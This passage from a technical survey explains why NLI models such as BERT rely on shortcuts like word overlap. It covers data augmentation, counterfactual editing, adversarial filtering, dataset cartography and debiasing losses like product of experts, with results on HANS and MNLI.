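McCoy and colleagues' evidence that architecture also matters is weaker. SPINN, which builds sentences from grammatical phrases, did better than ESIM on two kinds of non-entailed pair despite having the same training data. They take this as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts, which SPINN's structure helps it use. But SPINN labelled 11% of the non-entailed constituent pairs as non-entailed and also 7% of the entailed ones, so most of its advantage there could come from answering "entailment" a little less often.

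### Why training can prefer a cue to a perfect feature

The counts explain why a model loses little by using a cue, but not why it doesn't learn the intended rule, which would also get the 128 exceptions right. Du and colleagues describe simplicity bias, a general tendency of standard training to pick up simple features first and rely on them. Reading-comprehension models, for example, learn their shortcuts within the first few training steps.

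Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this in a case simple enough to work through. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A cue $z$ equals $y$ in 90% of the training examples and $-y$ in the rest. The model sees

$$x = [\,10z,\; y,\; \text{noise}\,],$$

so its second input is a perfect feature that gives the label away every time. The first input is only 90% reliable but ten times as large. The factor of ten stands for how easily the model can get at the cue.

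The model is linear, with weights $w_z$ on the cue and $w_y$ on the perfect feature. Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x})$. Suppose all weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times the input, times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. At the start that probability is one half for every example, so the first pushes are

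$$\text{cue: } \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10) = 4, \qquad \text{perfect feature: } \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.05. The cue now shifts the model's score by 4 in either direction, while the perfect feature shifts it by only 0.05. The model gives the correct label a probability of about 98% on cue-consistent examples and 2% on cue-conflicting ones.

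At the next step, the examples that conflict with the cue have the most influence on the update, because they are the ones the model gets wrong. The push on the cue is now $-0.83$ and the push on the perfect feature is $+0.11$. If the model had only these two inputs, further training would slowly shift it from relying on the cue to relying on the perfect feature.

The noise prevents this. In the main experiment, each of the 1,000 training examples also has 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. About 100 of the examples are cue-conflicting. The model can memorise these by putting small weights on their random numbers, and keep using the cue for the other 900. It reached 100% training accuracy this way. Puli and colleagues then tested it on new data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time. It scored about 90% on cue-consistent examples, about 30% on cue-conflicting ones and less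 than 40% overall, even though the perfect feature was still present.

Longer training did not solve the problem, for a mathematical reason. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the solution that does so by a given margin with the smallest overall weights. Because the cue is ten times as large as the perfect feature, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same score. Puli and colleagues proved that this solution depends more on the cue than on the perfect feature if the cue is large enough, there is enough noise, and exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples. This can happen even when the model has no more weights than training examples.

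BERT is far more complex than a linear model with two meaningful inputs. Puli and colleagues saw the same behaviour in neural networks, but nobody has a figure for BERT that corresponds to the factor of ten. The analogy is still plausible. It is probably easier for a transformer to detect that a word occurs in both sentences than to work out who did what to whom. The proportion of exceptions is also similar, at 11% of MNLI's full-overlap pairs, or 5% excluding those that the negation rule explains. A network with 110 million parameters also has ample capacity to memorise 128 pairs.

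### Pretraining and the few exceptions

If exceptions are so easy to memorise, it is surprising that pretrained models do better on HANS than models without pretraining. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, considered two explanations. Pretraining might let a model handle kinds of pair that its training set doesn't contain. Or it might help the model to learn more from the few cue-conflicting pairs that are there. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261. The difference presumably comes from how each team matched words.)

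To decide between the explanations, they sorted MNLI's non-entailed pairs by overlap, deleted increasing numbers of them starting from the highest, and retrained the models. As a control, they deleted the same numbers of pairs at random, which did no harm. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered HANS accuracy for every model. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did about as badly as models without pretraining, close to the 50% expected by chance. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

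This is good evidence for the second explanation. It also suggests that BERT learns about full overlap partly from exceptions with high but incomplete overlap. If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, it comes to about 25,000 pairs, so most of the deleted pairs must have had hypotheses with some words missing from the premise.

Rajaee and colleagues reported a result that seems to disagree. They used a mitigation that trains a model on all of MNLI, then continues on 66,000 pairs that a simple model had failed to learn or had forgotten. Removing the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from the 66,000 made little difference to the gains on HANS. But their models had already seen those pairs in the first round of training, so the two findings are compatible. In a separate experiment, they turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task to test BERT before fine-tuning, and found no preference for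 either label. The bias towards "entailment" appeared after a few training examples, and balancing those examples by overlap partly prevented it. The overlap bias therefore originates in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

The exceptions also take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, and the training loss on high-overlap exceptions took more than 15 to approach zero. Stopping training when the ordinary test score stops improving may therefore be too early. It is unclear how much this matters, because when Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of three, HANS accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 65.8% for BERT and didn't rise at all for RoBERTa.

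Pretraining helps much less on PAWS, the set of scrambled questions. RoBERTa-base scored 74.1% on HANS, but after training on QQP, which contains only 247 non-duplicate pairs with identical words, it scored 42.6% on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suspected that models also need more examples to learn PAWS pairs. To check, they trained models directly on 11,990 pairs from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose pairs come from a handful of templates, but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with all the pairs. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complicated grammar, so a few hundred exceptions help less.

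## Changing the training data

Models rely on cues because cues help predict the labels in the training pairs, so the most direct remedy is to change the pairs. Researchers have added pairs that contradict a cue, edited existing pairs, deleted pairs that a cue makes too easy, and built new datasets. None of these methods changes the model or its training objective.

### Adding pairs that contradict the cue

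MNLI has only a few hundred pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, leaving out any that appear in HANS, and retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs, a training set about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM did almost as well. The bag-of-words model still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, since it can't represent word order, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

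A model could reach 100% by memorising thirty templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times, each time leaving six templates out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Withheld template | Example | MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not entailed: subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 100% |
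| Not entailed: clause after a verb like "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% | 98% |
| Not entailed: conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 8% |
| Entailed: clause after a word like "because" | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | 100% | 3% |
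| Entailed: passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | 100% | 0% |

The clearest failure was on passive sentences. The added data left out entailed passives but still included non-entailed ones, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". BERT apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed". It also scored 0% in the reverse experiment, which left out the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones.

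BERT averaged 56% accuracy on the fifteen non-entailed templates when the template being tested was missing from its training data, up from 12% with MNLI alone. On the fifteen entailed templates, its accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. Its overall accuracy on unfamiliar templates therefore rose only from about 55% to 64%. On the separate set of animal comparisons, the full 30,000 pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are also short.

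In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer pairs and made them from MNLI's own sentences. Their program finds a sentence with a noun phrase on either side of the verb, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and swaps the two noun phrases. It then pairs the original sentence with the swapped one and labels the pair neutral. This label is sometimes wrong, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer. They also tried a mixture in which about half the pairs were swaps and half used the passive. Some of the passive hypotheses were entailed and some were not.

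| BERT's accuracy | MNLI only | 101 swaps | 405 swaps | 1,215 swaps | 405 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| HANS, overlap, entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% | 92% |
| HANS, overlap, not entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% | 64% |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% | 13% |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| HANS, overall | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% | 65% |

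About 400 swaps, equal to 0.1% of MNLI, produced most of the gain on overlap pairs, and tripling the number added little. Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. With 1,215 swaps, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with a relative clause, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", rose from 33% to 83%. This supports McCoy and colleagues' view that BERT's errors come more from MNLI than from gaps in its knowledge of grammar. Passives were again an exception, with accuracy on non-entailed pairs rising only from 1% to 13%. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT learned passives less well in pretraining.

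The swaps also made BERT worse at recognising entailed pairs. Every swapped pair has the same label, so BERT probably learned in part to answer "entailment" less often. The mixture includes some entailed pairs with high overlap, and BERT trained on it kept nearly all of its accuracy on entailed pairs. The mixture also gave the highest overall accuracy, but its lead over swapping alone was only two or three points, which is small given how much runs of the same model differ on HANS. Min and colleagues call swapping alone the most effective strategy because they judge by accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap.

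### Editing pairs so that the label changes

Unlike adding pairs from a template, editing existing pairs might not require knowing the cue. If someone changes only what is necessary to change a pair's label, every cue they leave alone will occur once with the old label and once with the new one.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers edit SNLI pairs to change their labels. In one task, workers rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the premise unchanged. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise twice and kept the hypothesis. For the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", one worker turned the contradiction "The man has no glasses" into the entailment "The man wears glasses". Three other workers checked each new pair.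 The training set has about 1,670 original pairs and four edited versions of each, or 8,300 pairs in all. Each edit took about four minutes and cost 65 cents, plus 15 cents per check.

The results for BERT-base were:

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI test set | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| The same pairs with their edits (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
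| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edits helped most where the premise had changed but the hypothesis had not, a case where a hypothesis-only rule must fail. They also removed most of the hypothesis cues. A hypothesis-only model scored 60.2% on SNLI when trained on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% when trained on the edited set. The drop is largely by design, because three of the five versions of each pair have the same hypothesis but three different labels.

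However, the edited test pairs come from the same workers following the same instructions, so results on them don't establish whether the benefit extends to other data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MNLI. It did no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, but it beat a model trained on the 1,670 originals alone, so the edits were useful as extra data. On Naik and colleagues' negation test, the model trained on the edited set did worse than both of the others. One likely reason is that the edited pairs repeat more wording, since they contain only about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word phrases as an ordinary sample of the same size.

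Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identified a deeper problem. Suppose a feature has the value $f$ in an original pair with label $y$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The edited version has label $-y$. If the edit leaves the feature alone, the two pairs together contribute

$$y f + (-y) f = 0$$

to the correlation between that feature and the label. This is how editing neutralises a cue, but real evidence that the editor happened not to touch disappears in the same way. In their example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" by replacing "eating" with "drinking". A model trained only on pairs like that would learn that the verb matters and the number doesn't, and would miss the contradiction in "The three children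 near the lady are eating something".

Joshi and He proved a version of this for a linear model with several real features and a cue. If the edits change only some of the real features, the model can end up further from the ideal, cue-free model than it would without any edits. In their standardised setting, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal (measured by the squared length of their mean vector).

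They then sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 pairs at a time. When trained on edits that insert words, it scored 79.3% on other insertions but only 55.0% on edits involving negation. Training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs gave 69.3% on the same negation edits. Covering more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even when the number of pairs stayed the same. As the number of pairs grew, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 pairs. Workers seem to run out of new kinds of edit while many sentences are still left to edit.

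Although the hypothesis-only score fell overall, the edits strengthened the best-known cues. Contradictions made up a larger share of hypotheses with a negation in the edited set than in the originals, and entailments made up a larger share of pairs with high overlap. In Kaushik and colleagues' word counts, "no" is one of the words that workers most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, which may explain the stronger negation cue. On MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis and a label other than contradiction, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on the same amount of SNLI.

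Larger edits might avoid some of this repetition. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite texts more freely. In some settings this gave better results than human edits, but they worked on sentiment classification, where the model labels a single text rather than a pair.

### Edits written by a language model

A language model can make edits like these cheaply and aim them at particular cues. In December 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* described a method that works on SNLI as follows:

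1. Find the two-word phrases most strongly associated with each label, such as "nobody is", and sample training pairs that contain them.
2. Have GPT-5-mini make a small change to the premise so that the label changes, and keep the hypothesis exactly as it was. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved two boys on a trampoline indoors.
3. Have two language models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check the label and the wording. Keep the pair only if both approve.
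4. Continue training a model that has already learned SNLI, using the 14,631 edited pairs, their originals and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Draw a fresh sample of ordinary pairs for each pass through the data.

Because the hypothesis stays the same, "nobody is" occurs equally often with the old label and the new one. Román Jaimes measured success by contrast consistency, which rose from 63.5% to 81.0% for ELECTRA-small, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Training on only the edited pairs and their originals gave the same consistency but reduced SNLI accuracy to 84.1%, so including fresh SNLI samples prevented most of the forgetting.

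The gain in consistency is less certain than it looks, because the 468 test edits came from the same pipeline as the training edits and targeted the same kind of phrase. There are no results for HANS, MNLI or any other outside test. The method also never edits a pair to make it neutral, so neutral pairs make up only a sixth of the edited pairs and their originals combined, and any trace of GPT-5-mini's style in a premise signals that the label is not neutral. Text written by language models can contain strong cues, so it is worth checking with a premise-only model whether these traces predict the label.

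### Deleting pairs that are too easy

Adversarial filtering takes the opposite approach and deletes pairs that a simple classifier finds easy, without anyone having to name the cue. The algorithm that researchers have used most on NLI is AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to clean up a set of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

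1. Train RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data. Use it to turn every remaining pair into a list of numbers, and discard the 10%.
2. Split the remaining pairs at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each pair $i$ a predictability score, the share of those predictions that were right:

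$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for pair } i}{\text{all predictions for pair } i}$$

4. Delete the pairs with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if they exceed a threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with the pairs that are left. Stop when too few pairs exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Each prediction comes from a classifier that has not trained on the pair, so a high score means that other pairs give the answer away. AFLite cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The table shows how RoBERTa-large did on the non-entailed half of HANS, averaged over five runs:

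| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 pairs chosen at random | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 pairs chosen by AFLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data gave better results on HANS than training on three times as much unfiltered data. But Le Bras and colleagues report only the non-entailed half of HANS, so some of the gain could come from the model answering "entailment" less often. Results on other tests were mixed. On a diagnostic set sorted by linguistic skill, accuracy rose about two points for world knowledge and fell nearly three for questions about who did what to whom.

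With a lower threshold, AFLite left only 92,000 pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original test set to 62.6% on a test set filtered in the same way, and the hypothesis-only score fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter must have removed many pairs that were easy for legitimate reasons and kept a larger share of the ambiguous or mislabelled ones.

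Gururangan and colleagues foresaw some of these problems in 2018. A model may learn something true from easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal, and may not learn it if those pairs are removed. Deleting pairs can also create a new cue. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 hypotheses containing "no", of which 800 are contradictions, 100 neutral and 100 entailed. If a filter deletes all 800 contradictions, "no" becomes a perfect sign that the label is neutral or entailment.

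AFLite is partly protected against this because it trains new classifiers after every round of deletions, and they can pick up a cue that the previous round created. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of pairs in one pass using a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 62.6% after AFLite's repeated rounds. The higher score suggests that the single pass left more cues for a model to exploit.

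### Choosing pairs by how a model learns them

Dataset cartography also selects a subset, but it uses the course of training rather than the predictions of a simple classifier. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a dataset and recorded, after each of $E$ epochs, the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to a pair's gold label. They then computed the mean, which they call confidence, and the standard deviation, which they call variability:

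$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_e - \hat{\mu})^2}.$$

Three invented pairs show how this sorts a dataset:

| Probability of the gold label over four epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 | easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | hard to learn |

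Most SNLI pairs are easy to learn, and many of the hard ones are mislabeled. Swayamdipta and colleagues therefore trained a new model on the third of the data with the highest variability. On SNLI it scored 92.2%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on all the data, and on the diagnostic set it scored 63.5%, compared with 61.8%. For MNLI, the matched score stayed at about 90% and the diagnostic score rose from 65.0% to 66.9%. Each figure is the best of three runs.

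Discarding too many easy pairs makes training fail. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, and it always scored at the majority baseline. Replacing some of those examples with easy ones made training succeed, but adding more easy examples lowered accuracy on the out-of-distribution test.

Examples that conflict with a cue also don't necessarily show high variability. BERT takes more than 15 epochs to fit MNLI's high-overlap exceptions, so after the few epochs of a normal run, many of them may look hard to learn and be grouped with mislabelled pairs. Filtering out the hard-to-learn region to remove bad labels could also remove the most useful counterexamples.

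### The limits of balancing

Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing cues across labels rather than deleting the pairs that contain them. In the example with "no", balancing means either deleting 700 of the 800 contradictions, which removes 70% of the sentences with that word, or writing 700 new neutral and 700 new entailed hypotheses that contain it.

Balancing one word across the labels is feasible, but *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can't solve the problem in general. Even when every single word is balanced, combinations of words can still correlate with the labels, and more powerful models find weaker and more complicated correlations. SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words allows almost 400 million two-word combinations, far more than the dataset has sentence pairs. If every combination of words, up to the whole sentence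 pair, occurred equally often with every label, the dataset would contain nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are knowledge about the world. For example, to remove the assumption that experts are sentient, a dataset would need as many non-sentient experts as sentient ones. They would rather give models richer context, let them decline to answer, and rely less on fine-tuning with large datasets.

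The argument works well against trying to remove every correlation, but it is weaker against balancing a particular cue known to cause errors. A reader doesn't need to assume by default that "no" means contradiction, because they can check the premise.

### Generating and collecting new pairs

Some researchers have replaced the training set altogether. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to generate labelled pairs like those in SNLI and MNLI. They then used the $z$ test to find significant word-label skews and discarded pairs that contributed to them. Models trained on the filtered data did better on a range of out-of-distribution and adversarial tests than models trained on the original datasets. The filter only covers features that someone has chosen to count, so it can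 miss other cues.

*WANLI* (2022) used dataset cartography to find ambiguous MNLI pairs and GPT-3 to write new pairs with similar reasoning. An automatic filter kept the new pairs most likely to be ambiguous, and crowd workers labelled them and revised them where necessary. The resulting dataset has 107,885 pairs, about a quarter as many as MNLI, but a model trained on it scored 11 points higher on HANS than one trained on MNLI. The human labels matter because the method selects borderline cases, where a generator's intended label is least reliable.

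Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a trained model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) gave each writer a short passage and a target label. The writer tried to come up with a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify, and saw the model's answer immediately. When the model was wrong, other people checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process. Three rounds, the first against BERT and the others against RoBERTa, produced about 163,000 training pairs.

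A writer trying to fool a trained model gains nothing from an obvious "nobody is", because the model has already learned which label usually goes with that phrase. But the pairs reflect the weaknesses of the models used to collect them, as Huang and colleagues point out, and a different model may have different weaknesses. The pairs are also hard to learn from. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large models trained on SNLI and then ANLI got only 48% to 65% right, depending on the round.

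Changing the instructions for ordinary crowd workers has produced mostly negative results. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) collected five datasets of 8,500 pairs each, one with a procedure like MNLI's and four with alternatives. In some of the alternatives, workers edited a sentence they were given instead of writing one from scratch. All four alternatives reduced the hypothesis cues, and the editing versions reduced them most. But when the researchers used the data to prepare models for other language tasks, none of the four beat the standard procedure, and neither did ANLI. This test measures how useful the data is in general, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on cue-conflicting pairs.

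Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists supervise data collection in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* The linguists reviewed each batch of pairs, identified gaps and overused strategies, and gave workers new constraints for the next batch. The resulting pairs were harder for models than those from an unsupervised group, and their labels were just as good. But training on them did not improve out-of-distribution accuracy, and a chatroom between linguists and workers made no measurable difference. Better collection procedures seem more useful for making test sets than training sets, at least at the scale of these trials.

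### Matching the method to the cue

If a cue is known and a program can reproduce it, adding training pairs is the best first choice. A few hundred may be enough, they take almost no effort to make, and MNLI accuracy hardly changes. The added pairs should cover both labels within each construction, since BERT failed on passives because it had seen them with only one label. They should also leave out some constructions for testing. If the cue is a word or phrase in the hypothesis, changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis works better, because it breaks the link between the phrase and the label without requiring a template.

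When the cue is unknown, AFLite has the strongest evidence among the methods that only remove data, but it discards two thirds of SNLI and makes the remaining labels less reliable. Looking for the cue first may be cheaper. An automated search like UNMASK's costs a few dollars, and once the cue is identified, adding or editing pairs can address it. Free-form human editing looks less attractive than it did in 2019, because workers tend to make the same few changes and each edit costs about as much as a new pair.

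Some datasets can't be collected again, because the annotators have gone or the labels took experts years to produce. Swapping subjects and objects still works for these datasets, since it needs only single sentences and no new annotation. Deleting pairs is riskier when nobody can replace them, so it is safer to keep every pair and use AFLite's or cartography's scores to give the easy ones less weight during training.

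## Changing the training objective when the cue is known

Researchers who can't change the training pairs can change the loss that training minimises. Ordinary cross-entropy weights every pair equally. Most methods that change the loss reduce a pair's influence when a known cue is enough to predict its label.

### A bias-only model and a main model

Much of the later work builds on a recipe from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*:

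1. Train a bias-only model, a deliberately limited classifier that has access to the cue and little else.
2. Freeze it. Train the main model on the same pairs, using the bias-only model's predictions to adjust the loss.
3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

The main model can be any ordinary sentence-pair model, such as BERT. For cues in the hypothesis, a hypothesis-only model can serve as the bias-only model. For the overlap cue that HANS tests, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features:

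- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether all of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise
- the percentage of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise
- the average distance from each premise word to the nearest hypothesis word, measured between word embeddings
- the largest of those distances

They made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it only had to separate entailment from the rest. They also gave entailed and non-entailed pairs equal total weight, because otherwise the classifier would have learned that two thirds of MNLI pairs are not entailed. None of the five features shows who did what to whom, so the classifier can't solve the task properly.

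Someone has to know about the cue to choose such features, although later methods can train a bias-only model without naming the cue.

### Reweighting and the product of experts

Suppose the bias-only model gives label $k$ the probability $b_k$, the main model gives it $p_k$, and the correct label is $y$. The simplest adjustment is reweighting, which multiplies the pair's loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

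$$L = -(1-b_y)\log p_y.$$

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

The loss is then $-\log \hat{p}_y$, and training adjusts only the main model.

For a pair with high overlap, the bias-only model might give entailment a probability of 0.90 and neutral and contradiction 0.05 each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label a probability of one third. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is that label's predicted probability minus one. A more negative gradient means that training pushes the logit up harder.

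| Correct label | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −0.67 | 0.10 × −0.67 = −0.07 | 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 |
| Neutral | −0.67 | 0.95 × −0.67 = −0.63 | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 |

Both methods barely update the model on a pair when the cue predicts the correct label. When the cue predicts the wrong label, reweighting leaves the update about as large as in ordinary training, while the product makes it over 40% larger and pushes the entailment logit down almost three times as hard (0.90 against 0.33).

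The difference matters more over many pairs. Suppose 100 pairs have these features and the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate, so that 90 pairs are entailed, five are neutral and five are contradictions. Under the product, the gradient on the entailment logit is −0.10 for each of the 90 entailed pairs and +0.90 for each of the other ten, so the total is zero. Learning that high overlap means entailment therefore doesn't lower the main model's loss, which can fall only if the model finds something else that separates the 90 pairs from the ten. Under reweighting, the 90 entailed pairs have a total weight of 9 and the other ten a total weight of 9.5. Entailment still has 49% of the weight rather than an equal third, so learning a weaker version of the cue still lowers the loss.

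Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument for the product. Split a pair $x$ into the cue, $x^b$, and everything else, $x^{-b}$. Assume that the two are conditionally independent given the label, meaning that for someone who already knows the label, the cue carries no further information about the rest of the pair. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}.$$

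If the labels are balanced, $p(y)$ is the same for every label and drops out. The bias-only model supplies $p(y \mid x^b)$, which leaves the main model to supply $p(y \mid x^{-b})$, the prediction from everything except the cue. But the main model still reads the whole pair, so nothing guarantees that it will learn this distribution. The independence assumption is also doubtful for overlap. For example, a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words tends to be shorter than the premise, whatever the label.

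### Artificial cues that defeat each method

Clark and colleagues put artificial cues into MNLI to see where the methods fail. They added a token to the front of each hypothesis and trained the bias-only model on that token alone. The token was random in the test set. A model trained with random tokens as well scored about 79%, which is the highest score a mitigation method could be expected to reach.

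In the "Excluder" version, the token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it effectively rules out the label it names. The bias-only model splits its probability between the other two labels, giving the correct one about 50% on almost every pair. Reweighting therefore gives nearly all pairs the same weight. By the same arithmetic as above, the excluded label's share of the total weight rises only from 3% to about 5.5%. Reweighting scored 70.4%, barely above the untreated model's 68.1%, while the product scored 77.3%.

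The "Dependent" version breaks the independence assumption. The front token matches the label nine times out of ten in 80% of pairs and is random in the rest. A second token at the end of the hypothesis marks which kind of pair it is, but only the main model receives it. When the marker shows that the front token is random, the main model learns to offset the bias-only model's misplaced confidence by lowering its own probability for the label the front token indicates. The bias-only model is removed at test time, but the main model still makes this correction, so it gave that label an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%. The product scored 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for the untreated model.

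Learned-mixin, another of Clark and colleagues' methods, lets the main model decide how much the bias-only model should count for each pair:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{v\cdot h(x)}\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $v$ is a vector learned with the other parameters. Setting $g = 1$ gives the product, and setting $g = 0$ gives ordinary training. On the Dependent data, $g$ averaged 1.91 when the front token was informative and 0.00 when it was random, and accuracy rose to 75.8%.

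However, the main model can also set $g$ to zero everywhere and learn the cue itself. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j.$$

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally probable, as they are when $g = 0$. For the pair with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), $H$ is 1.10 at $g = 0$ and 0.39 at $g = 1$, so the penalty favours using the bias-only model. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, needs tuning, and Clark and colleagues tuned it on the test set.

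### Results on HANS

The table shows Clark and colleagues' results for BERT trained on MNLI, averaged over eight runs. The columns for the entailed and non-entailed halves give the average score across the three shortcuts. The last column covers both halves of the lexical-overlap pairs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, overall | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | Lexical overlap, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
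| Untreated | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% | 72.7% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% | 75.5% |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% | 78.5% |

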